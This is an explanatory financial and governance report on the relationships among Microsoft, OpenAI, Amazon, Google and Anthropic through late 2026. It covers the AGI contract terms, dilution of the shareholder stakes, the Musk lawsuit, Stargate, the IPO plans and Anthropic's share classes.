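Under the original clause, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit would decide when a system qualified as AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That system would then fall outside Microsoft's licence and the other commercial terms, so Microsoft could neither use it nor collect revenue from it. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models and to its share of OpenAI's profits.

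Microsoft could accept this in 2019 because AGI seemed remote. By 2023 it seemed closer, and the companies added a second test, which The Information and Wired later described. OpenAI could claim "sufficient AGI" when it had a system that could earn its early investors their maximum returns, a total of about $100 billion. Microsoft had to approve the claim. The financial test was easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it had little to do with intelligence, since a very capable model could fail because it was expensive to run, and a mediocre one might pass if its developer had a good advertising business.

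The contract also reportedly barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, either by itself or with other partners. Microsoft depended on OpenAI for its best models and could lose access to their successors, but it had limited freedom to prepare for that loss.

OpenAI also had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early. Under the terms in force after October 2025, for example, the revenue share depended on AGI. If OpenAI had sales of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of them, each year before a declaration took effect would cost it $10 billion. OpenAI's directors would have been deciding a vague scientific question with that much money at stake, and Microsoft would have had just as strong a reason to dispute their answer. In February 2025, Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

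The October agreement addressed this conflict by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI before it affected the contract. The experts would have had less to gain from a particular answer than the companies did. But the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply, so it is unclear whether the experts would have found the question any easier to answer.

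The agreement also reduced what Microsoft would lose. Its rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, with what the companies called appropriate safety guardrails. Verification would still end the licence's exclusivity, Azure's exclusive hold on the API and the revenue share. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run until 2030. These methods included models built only for research or internal use, but Microsoft would keep the architecture and weights of other models and the code for running and adjusting them. Losing the methods would have made it harder for Microsoft to develop the next model, but it could have gone on using the ones it had.

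Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, a limit on computing power would apply, but the companies set that limit well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of 2025.

The April 2026 amendment removed AGI from the announced terms. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The companies said the change would make the partnership more predictable, and there are good reasons to think this was the real motive. Microsoft could not easily plan around income that might stop whenever a panel decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, and investors could not easily value a company whose largest royalty had no fixed end. The cap now serves the AGI provision's financial purpose, which was to limit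 what OpenAI could owe. The same amendment ended exclusivity, the other main term that had depended on AGI.

In exchange for this certainty, OpenAI may have to keep paying Microsoft for three more years if it develops AGI in 2027. It also gave up the principle behind the original 2019 clause, that the directors of a non-profit could keep AGI out of an investor's hands. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, however capable they become, although the licence is no longer exclusive.

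### From 32.5% to about 25%

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 27% in October 2025. News reports often still give that figure, but it is out of date because OpenAI has since issued many new shares. After a funding round, an existing owner's new percentage is the old one multiplied by (1 − new money ÷ valuation), where the valuation includes the new money.

Microsoft would have held 32.5% of OpenAI without the funding rounds that OpenAI described in 2025 as recent. Two were large. In October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and in March 2025 others agreed to put in $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The first round would reduce a 32.5% stake to 31.1%, and the second would reduce it to 27.0%, almost exactly the published figure for Microsoft's stake.

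OpenAI completed its next funding round in March 2026, with commitments of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. New investors would therefore get 14.3% of the company, and everyone else's stake would shrink to 85.7% of its former size. Microsoft's would fall from 27% to 23.1%.

Microsoft's own reports show a slower decline. Game Industry Library's summary of a quarterly filing puts the stake at approximately 27% at the end of December 2025. The annual report for the year to June 2026 puts it at approximately 25%, which is lower than most news reports claim but higher than the calculated figure. Rounding alone can't explain the gap between the reported and calculated figures, because the full $122 billion would have reduced even a 27.4% stake to 23.5%.

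The most likely explanation is that some of the new investors had not yet paid. OpenAI was worth $730 billion before the round, so Microsoft's stake would be 25% if about $58 billion of the $122 billion had arrived. Because both percentages are rounded, any amount from roughly $30 billion to $90 billion would fit. The reported stake may also be out of date, since Microsoft's accounting rules let it record investments of this kind up to three months late. Once all the money has arrived, the stake should be close to 23%, unless OpenAI has also issued other shares.

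Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has risen in value despite dilution. At the price of the 2026 round, it is worth about $197 billion, up from $135 billion in October 2025. Microsoft has paid in $11.9 billion. Very little of the gain appears on its balance sheet because it uses the equity method for OpenAI, recording changes in its claim on OpenAI's net assets rather than the price other investors would pay for the shares. In June 2026, Microsoft valued all its equity-method investments, including OpenAI, at a combined $12.0 billion.

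Under the same method, an investor can record a profit when its stake is diluted. Suppose a company has net assets of $10 billion and an early investor is entitled to 30% of them, or $3 billion. A new investor then pays the company $10 billion for a 10% stake. The early investor's share falls to 27%, but net assets are now $20 billion, so its claim rises to $5.4 billion and it records a gain of $2.4 billion. Microsoft reported net losses on OpenAI of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 because OpenAI spent more than it earned. In fiscal 2026 it reported a net gain of $6.5 billion, but this was mainly due to the dilution that came with OpenAI's conversion and does not show that OpenAI had become profitable.

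### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. This was about 7% of its total revenue of $331.8 billion, and twice what it had paid into OpenAI since 2019. The figure combines OpenAI's spending on Azure with its revenue-share payments. Microsoft has to build and run data centres to earn the Azure revenue, while the revenue-share payments cost it almost nothing. The annual report gives only the total, so it is impossible to tell how profitable the business is.

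The amount is growing quickly. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and its Surface computers. A year at that rate would bring in $40 billion.

The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* cites Bloomberg's estimate that OpenAI supplied more than half of Microsoft's AI sales in fiscal 2026. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At reproduces the calculation, which puts the likely share at about 70%. Bloomberg assumed that Microsoft's AI sales had kept growing at the 123% annual rate that the company reported for March, which would have brought them to roughly $34 billion for the year. The exact share depends on that assumption, but it would be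 below half only if Microsoft's AI sales exceeded $48 billion.

OpenAI also accounts for much of Microsoft's backlog, which is work that customers have ordered but Microsoft has not yet delivered. The backlog was $625 billion at the end of 2025, and 45% of it came from OpenAI, according to Foley. That is about $280 billion from a customer that was still losing money. Even if the whole $10 billion of the September quarter had been spending on Azure, OpenAI would need more than six years at that rate to spend the $250 billion it promised in October 2025.

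Microsoft therefore stands to gain from OpenAI's success, and would lose from its failure, as a supplier, a shareholder and a recipient of part of its revenue. In June 2026 OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills, equal to about three months of that year's revenue from OpenAI. That sum is manageable for Microsoft, which made $133.7 billion in profit over the year. The greater risk is that Microsoft builds data centres for OpenAI's future needs and then has to find other customers for them. Microsoft's spending on property and equipment rose from $64.6 billion in fiscal 2025 to $115.9 billion in fiscal 2026, though much of that was for other customers and its own products.

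The stake itself matters much less to Microsoft's quarterly profits. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, for the three months to September 2026, show that its investment in OpenAI added $207 million to net income of $36.6 billion. A year earlier, the investment had reduced net income by $3.1 billion.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft began building a replacement for OpenAI's models well before it was free to compete at the frontier. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, to run a new AI division. In August 2025 the division introduced MAI-1-preview, the first large language model it had trained entirely by itself, using about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a modest number by the standards of the leading developers.

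The October agreement removed the main obstacle, and Microsoft formed a "superintelligence" team the following month. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) collects Suleyman's remarks from interviews in the first half of 2026. Suleyman said that Microsoft had been "sort of set free" from its contract and now had seven new models for different tasks. He wanted Microsoft to become one of the four leading AI laboratories, alongside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that it could not depend on another company forever for such valuable technology.

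Suleyman also said that Microsoft would have to show it could build everything from scratch. According to Dellinger, the company denies distilling OpenAI's models, which would mean training its own models on their answers. But Microsoft has had years of access to OpenAI's work, and its engineers can't forget what they have learned from it. The companies did not announce in April whether Microsoft would keep its separate rights to OpenAI's research methods.

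By July 2026 Microsoft was relying on a mix of its own models and those of other developers, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Those developers include Anthropic, in which Microsoft also owns a stake. However, The Next Web reported that around the time Microsoft disclosed its $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, an executive told Microsoft's own staff to use OpenAI's model by default.

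Microsoft's models still trail the leaders', but lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, since the company spends more on data centres in a year than OpenAI has raised in most of its funding rounds. Microsoft has to divide its chips between Suleyman's team, its own products and its cloud customers, including OpenAI, the largest. It also has less reason to hurry than a developer that can sell only its own models, because its licence gives it OpenAI's models until 2032.

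## OpenAI's other owners and who controls it

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder but elects none of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation, the original non-profit, appoints all of them, although it owns a little less than a quarter of the company. SoftBank and Amazon have together promised OpenAI about $115 billion, and neither can choose a director.

### How the foundation keeps control

OpenAI's business belongs to a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. When the company took that form in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Once every investor in the March 2026 funding round has paid, the foundation will own about 22%, worth about $190 billion at that round's price.

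Dilution does not weaken the foundation's control, because its power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes from special rights, not from the number of shares it owns. The company's directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and the foundation can replace those directors at any time. The foundation's own directors choose their successors, as the boards of many American charities do.

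The attorneys general of Delaware, where the non-profit was registered, and California, where it worked, could have gone to court to stop it from giving away charitable assets. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the conversion, on several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
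- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand stronger safeguards or stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own rules would allow.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer. Within a year, at least one more foundation director had to be someone outside the company's board.
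- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before it makes major changes to its governance.

The rule about safety is much stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations. If delaying a risky model for three months would cost $10 billion in sales, the directors of another public benefit corporation could count that loss as a reason to release the model, but OpenAI's directors could not. In practice, though, OpenAI's directors have a large say in whether a decision counts as a safety question.

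### Objections and replies

When the conversion took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company, Altman included. The board with the power to replace the company's directors therefore consisted mostly of those same directors. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that this made the foundation's control illusory. The attorneys general required only two directors to serve on the foundation's board alone, too few to outvote the rest.

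In November 2023, the non-profit's directors used their undisputed right to dismiss Altman, but had to take him back within days. The directors would probably find it harder to resist the staff now, because the staff have more money at stake. Brockman said in court in 2026 that his own stake was worth about $30 billion. The foundation also has a conflict of interest, because almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Stopping an important model could cost it billions of dollars that it had meant to give away.

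Other critics, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, say the foundation got far too little. Under the old structure, investors' profits were capped, and the non-profit would have received anything above the cap. It gave up that claim for a quarter of the shares. Whether this was a bad deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The non-profit would have received most of the gains under the old terms if AGI made the company worth tens of trillions of dollars. But if OpenAI becomes an ordinary technology giant, profits might never have reached the cap, and the old claim would have been worth far less than the shares.

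OpenAI's main reply is that it could not have raised enough money without offering investors conventional shares. It also points to the wealth of the foundation, which it called "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever" in a January 2026 statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The foundation plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from AI risks. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about price, but it doesn't make the foundation's directors more independent of the company.

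### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. This was a donation to a charity, so he received no shares. He first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in a federal court that August. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) accused Altman, Brockman and others of turning charitable assets into "a wealth machine for themselves, Microsoft, and Silicon Valley insiders". His two main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used gifts for a purpose other than the one promised. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a court filing that Microsoft was a defendant only on the claim that it had helped with the breach of trust.

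In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to block the conversion before a trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found the founders' early emails "highly suggestive" but considered it a toss-up whether a charitable trust had ever existed. She also saw evidence that Musk had thought about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. In April, California's attorney general refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, and OpenAI submitted that decision to the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

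In February 2025, while his lawsuit was under way, Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, and its board declined. By October the foundation's shares were worth more than that, but the offer would also have given Musk's group control of the company.

OpenAI had wanted to end the non-profit's control, but in May 2025, while Musk's lawsuit was under way, it announced that the non-profit would keep control. Pressure from the attorneys general and former employees probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit.

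The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and change the company's structure, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). He also sought up to $134 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jurors. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit forever and that Musk, who now ran a competitor, was angry because he had failed to get control. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

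On 18 May, after two hours of discussion, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she adopted it and dismissed his claims. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, though some news reports presented the verdict as a finding that it had not.

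Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he won, the case would probably go to another trial. No court has decided whether the conversion broke a charitable trust, so OpenAI's structure depends mainly on its agreements with the two attorneys general.

### The largest shareholders

The stakes in this table are estimates that assume investors pay everything they promised in the March 2026 round. They leave out the round that OpenAI began in the autumn.

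| Shareholder | Money paid or promised | Estimated stake |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $13 billion | 23% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None; it received its shares in the conversion | 22% |
| SoftBank | About $65 billion | 13% |
| Amazon | $50 billion | 5–6% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion in the March round | 3–4% |
| Employees and other investors | Various | About a third |

Microsoft's stake is about four times Amazon's, for roughly a quarter of the money, because it invested when OpenAI was worth far less.

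### Amazon's $50 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion later. It tied the $35 billion to two milestones, a public listing of OpenAI's shares and a major technical breakthrough, according to the Financial Times reporting summarised in 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026). By the end of July, Amazon had paid the full $50 billion, although OpenAI had reached neither milestone.

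Amazon disclosed the payments in a quarterly filing, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. It paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June. It bought preferred shares, which typically have a claim ahead of ordinary shares if a company fails. The preferred shares will become ordinary shares if OpenAI goes public, and Amazon expects to have to wait after that before selling any.

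Press reports put the resulting stake at about 5%. But $50 billion is 5.9% of the round's $852 billion valuation, so either the reports rounded down or OpenAI has issued more shares to others.

The investment came with a much larger compute commitment. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon over seven years. In February 2026 it added $100 billion over eight years and promised to use about two gigawatts of capacity based on Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium. If OpenAI spread this spending evenly, it would pay Amazon about $18 billion a year, and Amazon would take in as much as it had invested in less than three years. Amazon would not recover its investment that quickly, because it would have to build and run the data centres out of that revenue. The two sides have also taken different risks, since Amazon has paid its $50 billion and OpenAI has mostly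 promised to pay later.

### Why Amazon backed a second developer

Amazon already owned a larger share of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, but it had good reasons to want a stake in both. Until April 2026 Amazon's cloud could not offer OpenAI's API, and customers who bought the API through Microsoft's cloud might have moved other work there too. OpenAI is also a second very large customer for Trainium, which had depended heavily on Anthropic. Because the order of the leading developers changes often, owning part of two is safer than relying on one.

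The Information suggested another motive in an article written before the terms were final. OpenAI's suppliers were borrowing heavily to build data centres for it, and lenders had begun to doubt that it could pay. An investment from a rich technology company reassured those lenders, and the investor did not have to count it as capital spending. The article also questioned the whole round, arguing that the sums made little sense given OpenAI's losses and competition.

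The order of events suggests that cloud sales mattered most to Amazon. It held back $35 billion while Microsoft's contract restricted what Amazon could sell. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights on 27 April, and people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this persuaded Amazon to pay in full. Amazon would have had less reason to wait if it had invested only because it thought the shares were cheap.

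### SoftBank's borrowed stake

SoftBank, which Masayoshi Son runs, first bought OpenAI shares in 2024. In March 2025 it led the $40 billion round, promising about $30 billion of its own and finding other investors for the rest. It could have cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not completed its conversion by the end of the year. The conversion closed in October, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion in December, which brought its stake to about 11%.

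In February 2026 SoftBank promised $30 billion more, in three equal instalments due in April, July and October. That raised its total commitment to about $65 billion and its expected stake to about 13%.

SoftBank did not have this much cash. It sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in October 2025, along with shares in the phone company T-Mobile US, and it borrowed against its shares in Arm, the British chip designer it controls. In March 2026 it arranged a short-term bank loan of up to $40 billion, largely to pay for its investment in OpenAI.

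This makes SoftBank more financially vulnerable than Amazon, whose other businesses produce enough cash to absorb a loss. If Arm's share price fell far enough, lenders could demand repayment or more collateral. SoftBank cannot easily sell OpenAI shares to raise the money until OpenAI lists. A short-term loan is poorly suited to an investment that is hard to sell, so SoftBank probably has more to lose from a delayed listing than any other large shareholder.

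### What Stargate has paid for

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, announced the Stargate venture at the White House in January 2025. They said it would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was to be responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

Press reports at the time said the partners planned to contribute about $52 billion of the $500 billion themselves, with about $19 billion each from SoftBank and OpenAI and about $7 billion each from Oracle and MGX. The venture was to borrow most of the rest. Six months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not yet completed a deal for a single data centre.

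Construction went ahead, but largely under separate contracts that carry the Stargate name. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, a company called Crusoe puts up the buildings, Oracle leases them and fills them with chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing. OpenAI's largest contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, beginning in 2027. OpenAI will have to pay most of that from revenue it does not yet have.

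Oracle has to spend money long before then. In early 2026 it sold $25 billion of bonds and said it would raise half of the capital it needed that year by selling shares. Investors placed orders for $125 billion of the bonds, although Oracle's existing debt had been trading at prices typical of risky companies. According to The Information, OpenAI had in effect used the balance sheets of partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave to pay for its data centres. The $500 billion figure is therefore better understood as the rough cost of everything the partners hope to build than as money they have already raised.

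### The postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing on 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict in Musk's case. Reuters had reported a possible debut in September at a value of up to $1 trillion. But OpenAI said "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026).

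In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. He told Fortune that the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". Days earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of recklessness. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the concern seriously but wondered whether distant dangers were easier to discuss than present ones. OpenAI had a more immediate problem, because listing would have required it to publish a prospectus, the document that sets out a company's finances for investors, and this would have shown very large losses. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying staff in shares, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

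OpenAI turned to private investors instead, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. At the end of October, during a sharp fall in AI shares, it cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It had secured about $11 billion by then, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), on the investment site HedgeCo. By 1 December OpenAI had extended the deadline for the smaller round but still not completed it. It has delayed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

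The reduced valuation is still about 47% above the March valuation of $852 billion. But OpenAI's earlier rounds had usually raised more than planned, and this time an adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested. 金融界's *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (2026) reports the adviser's comment and lists MGX, SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue among the expected buyers. MGX and SoftBank are already partners in Stargate, and OpenAI has been pressing existing shareholders to take part in the round.

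Anthropic's listing in November made the round harder to sell, because investors could now compare OpenAI with a rival that had a public share price. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the start of December. Some investors in both companies thought that OpenAI should be worth at least 20% less than Anthropic, given its losses, or no more than $1.12 trillion. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter, and told investors to expect sales of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027.

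New shares worth $20 billion would shrink existing owners' stakes by only 1.6% and would not affect the foundation's right to appoint directors. The cash matters more, since it would cover about four and a half months of operating losses at the third quarter's rate. It would last somewhat longer in practice because those losses include pay in shares, which uses no cash. Two of OpenAI's investors told the Financial Times that unless market sentiment improves quickly, the company may have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

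## Anthropic and its shareholders Amazon and Google

Amazon has put more money into OpenAI than into Anthropic, but it owns a much larger part of Anthropic because it invested when the company was worth far less. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude, owns almost as much of Anthropic as Amazon does. The two companies together held 28% of Anthropic when its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Their shares carry no ordinary votes, but Amazon and Google rent Anthropic much of its compute and, together with Microsoft, handle nearly half of its sales.

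### The early investors and FTX

Anthropic's first outside investors were mostly rich individuals, several of them worried about the dangers of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also took part. The price was $2.57 a share, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024). That equals about 26 cents after Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September 2026, compared with the $83 a share the public paid two months after the split.

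Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic through his companies in April 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said he kept Bankman-Fried off the board and sold him non-voting shares. Amazon and Google later accepted similar terms.

FTX went bankrupt that November, and the managers of the bankruptcy inherited a stake in Anthropic of just under 8%. They needed cash to repay FTX's customers, so they sold about two thirds of the stake in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest in June for $452 million. An investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi was the largest buyer in the first sale. Both sales were at about $30 a share, the same price as in Anthropic's funding round that winter, so the managers do not seem to have sold at a discount. They got back 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid. At the listing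 price, the same shares would have been worth about $37 billion, far more than FTX had owed its customers.

### How Amazon and Google invested

Google reportedly paid about $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic around the start of 2023. In October 2023 it promised up to $2 billion more, and in early 2025 it promised another $1 billion. Court documents later put its stake at about 14%, with a contractual limit of 15%, Fortune (2026) reported.

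Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic in September 2023. It had invested $4 billion by the following March and agreed in November 2024 to invest another $4 billion, all through convertible notes. In return, Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's Trainium chips.

The sums grew much larger in 2026. Google bought $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought $5 billion under one signed in April, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Google offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until the end of 2030 if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute contracts. Amazon offered up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a compute capacity milestone under its contracts with Amazon.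 Amazon's offer is a case of circular financing, because the money arrives as Anthropic's use of Amazon's data centres grows.

By the eve of the listing, Amazon had put in about $18 billion in total and Google about $23 billion.

### The listing and the $26 billion private placement

Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees. On the day the offering closed, it raised another $26.0 billion in a private placement, a sale of shares directly to chosen buyers. Anthropic (2026) named seven of them, all of which bought non-voting shares at the public price of $83 each. Google and the chip maker Nvidia each paid $10 billion, and the chip maker AMD paid $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron paid $1 billion each, and an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC paid $500 million. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or compute, directly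 or through partners.

Almost half of this was money that Anthropic might have received anyway. Google's purchase used up half of the $20 billion it had offered in March, and AMD's counted towards an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic exchanged $12.5 billion of conditional financing for the same amount in cash. Anthropic no longer has to meet revenue targets or wait for chip deliveries to get that money, but it has less financing left to request later.

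Together the seven purchases bought only 2.4% of Anthropic. Most of Google's stake, and all of Amazon's, came from earlier deals.

### How large the two stakes are

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is 14.6% and Google's is 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Some articles give 14.7% and 13.7%, which come from a preliminary prospectus described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic had assumed a price of $74 a share, at which Google's $10 billion would have bought 135 million shares, but the actual price was $83, so Google got 120 million. Anthropic also sold more shares to the public than it had planned, which diluted both companies' stakes.

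Even the final figures were slightly out of date within a day, because the banks running the sale exercised in full their option to buy 147 million extra shares, which the figures leave out. The stakes also depend on whether the total includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects the share counts from the prospectus, and the percentages below are calculated from them.

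| What the total includes | Total shares | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence after the offering and private placement | 13.22 billion | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| The same, plus the banks' extra shares | 13.37 billion | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| The first total, plus Amazon's remaining notes if it converted them all | 14.77 billion | 23.6% | 12.0% |
| The first total, plus all promised shares, including those for Amazon's notes and for staff | 18.14 billion | 19.2% | 9.8% |

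The same choice explains why Anthropic seemed to have two valuations on its first day. At $83 a share, its existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion in most headlines also counts promised shares.

### Amazon's notes and the 12% limit

Just before the listing, Amazon still held convertible notes with $6.2 billion of principal, which gave it a right to about 1.84 billion shares at a fixed price of about $3.37 each. But its agreement with Anthropic caps Amazon's ownership at 12%, so at the listing it could convert notes into only 293 million shares. The notes for the other 1.55 billion shares convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic has to repay any that are left when they mature.

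If Amazon converted all its remaining notes at once, it would own 3.48 billion shares out of 14.77 billion, which is the 23.6% in the table.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic despite a 12% cap, most likely because the two percentages are shares of different totals. The 14.6% is a share of the 13.2 billion shares in existence. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, so the cap probably also counts many of the shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others. Existing and promised shares, excluding Amazon's unconverted notes, come to 16.6 billion. This is close to 16.1 billion, but the contract must define the total slightly differently.

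Amazon can also waive the cap, but chose not to for the listing. Unless Amazon waives it or sells some of its shares, Anthropic would have to issue more than 11 billion new shares to others before the last notes could convert. Waiting costs Amazon little for now because its conversion price is fixed. But if the notes matured, Amazon would get back about $5 billion of principal instead of shares worth $128 billion at the listing price, so it will presumably waive the cap or sell other shares before then.

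The notes matter for Amazon's wealth much more than for its influence, since they convert into shares without votes.

### Gains on paper

At $83 a share, Amazon's existing shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Together the two companies had paid roughly $51 billion, so their combined gain was close to $260 billion, excluding the $128 billion of shares Amazon could still receive from its notes.

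Amazon had already reported much of its gain. In the first quarter of 2026, its stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its pre-tax profit, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter, it raised its valuation of its Anthropic shares by another $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In the third quarter, the increase was only $39 million.

The gains were uneven because of an accounting rule. Until the listing, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares at the most recent price it could observe, which changed when Anthropic raised money. A funding round in May and June valued Anthropic at $965 billion and produced the second-quarter jump. Anthropic held no comparable round over the summer, so Amazon had almost no gain to report.

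Amazon values its notes differently. Every quarter it estimates what they would sell for, and records any increase in a separate account that does not affect its reported profit. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares at $56.40 each and the shares its notes could become at $79.44, although both were claims on the same company. The total was $238.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared these figures with Anthropic's own accounts. Anthropic values the same notes at $130.5 billion, which is $15.7 billion less than Amazon does. Neither company has made an obvious mistake, since both were estimating the price of something that nobody had sold.

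For Anthropic, the notes are a debt that grows as the company's value rises. It recorded a charge of $94.3 billion for this in the nine months to September, when its revenue was about $33 billion. The charge makes its results look much worse, but no cash left the company. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, at $3.9 billion. Now that the shares trade publicly, the value of the notes will move with the share price. A $10 fall in the share price would reduce the value of the remaining notes by about $15 billion, which would appear as a loss in Amazon's separate account and as a gain in Anthropic's results.

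Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its stake. Its filings for 2026 attribute such gains largely to "a private company" and do not name Anthropic.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has divided votes and profits among five classes of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, sets out the rights of each class.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
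|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
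| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

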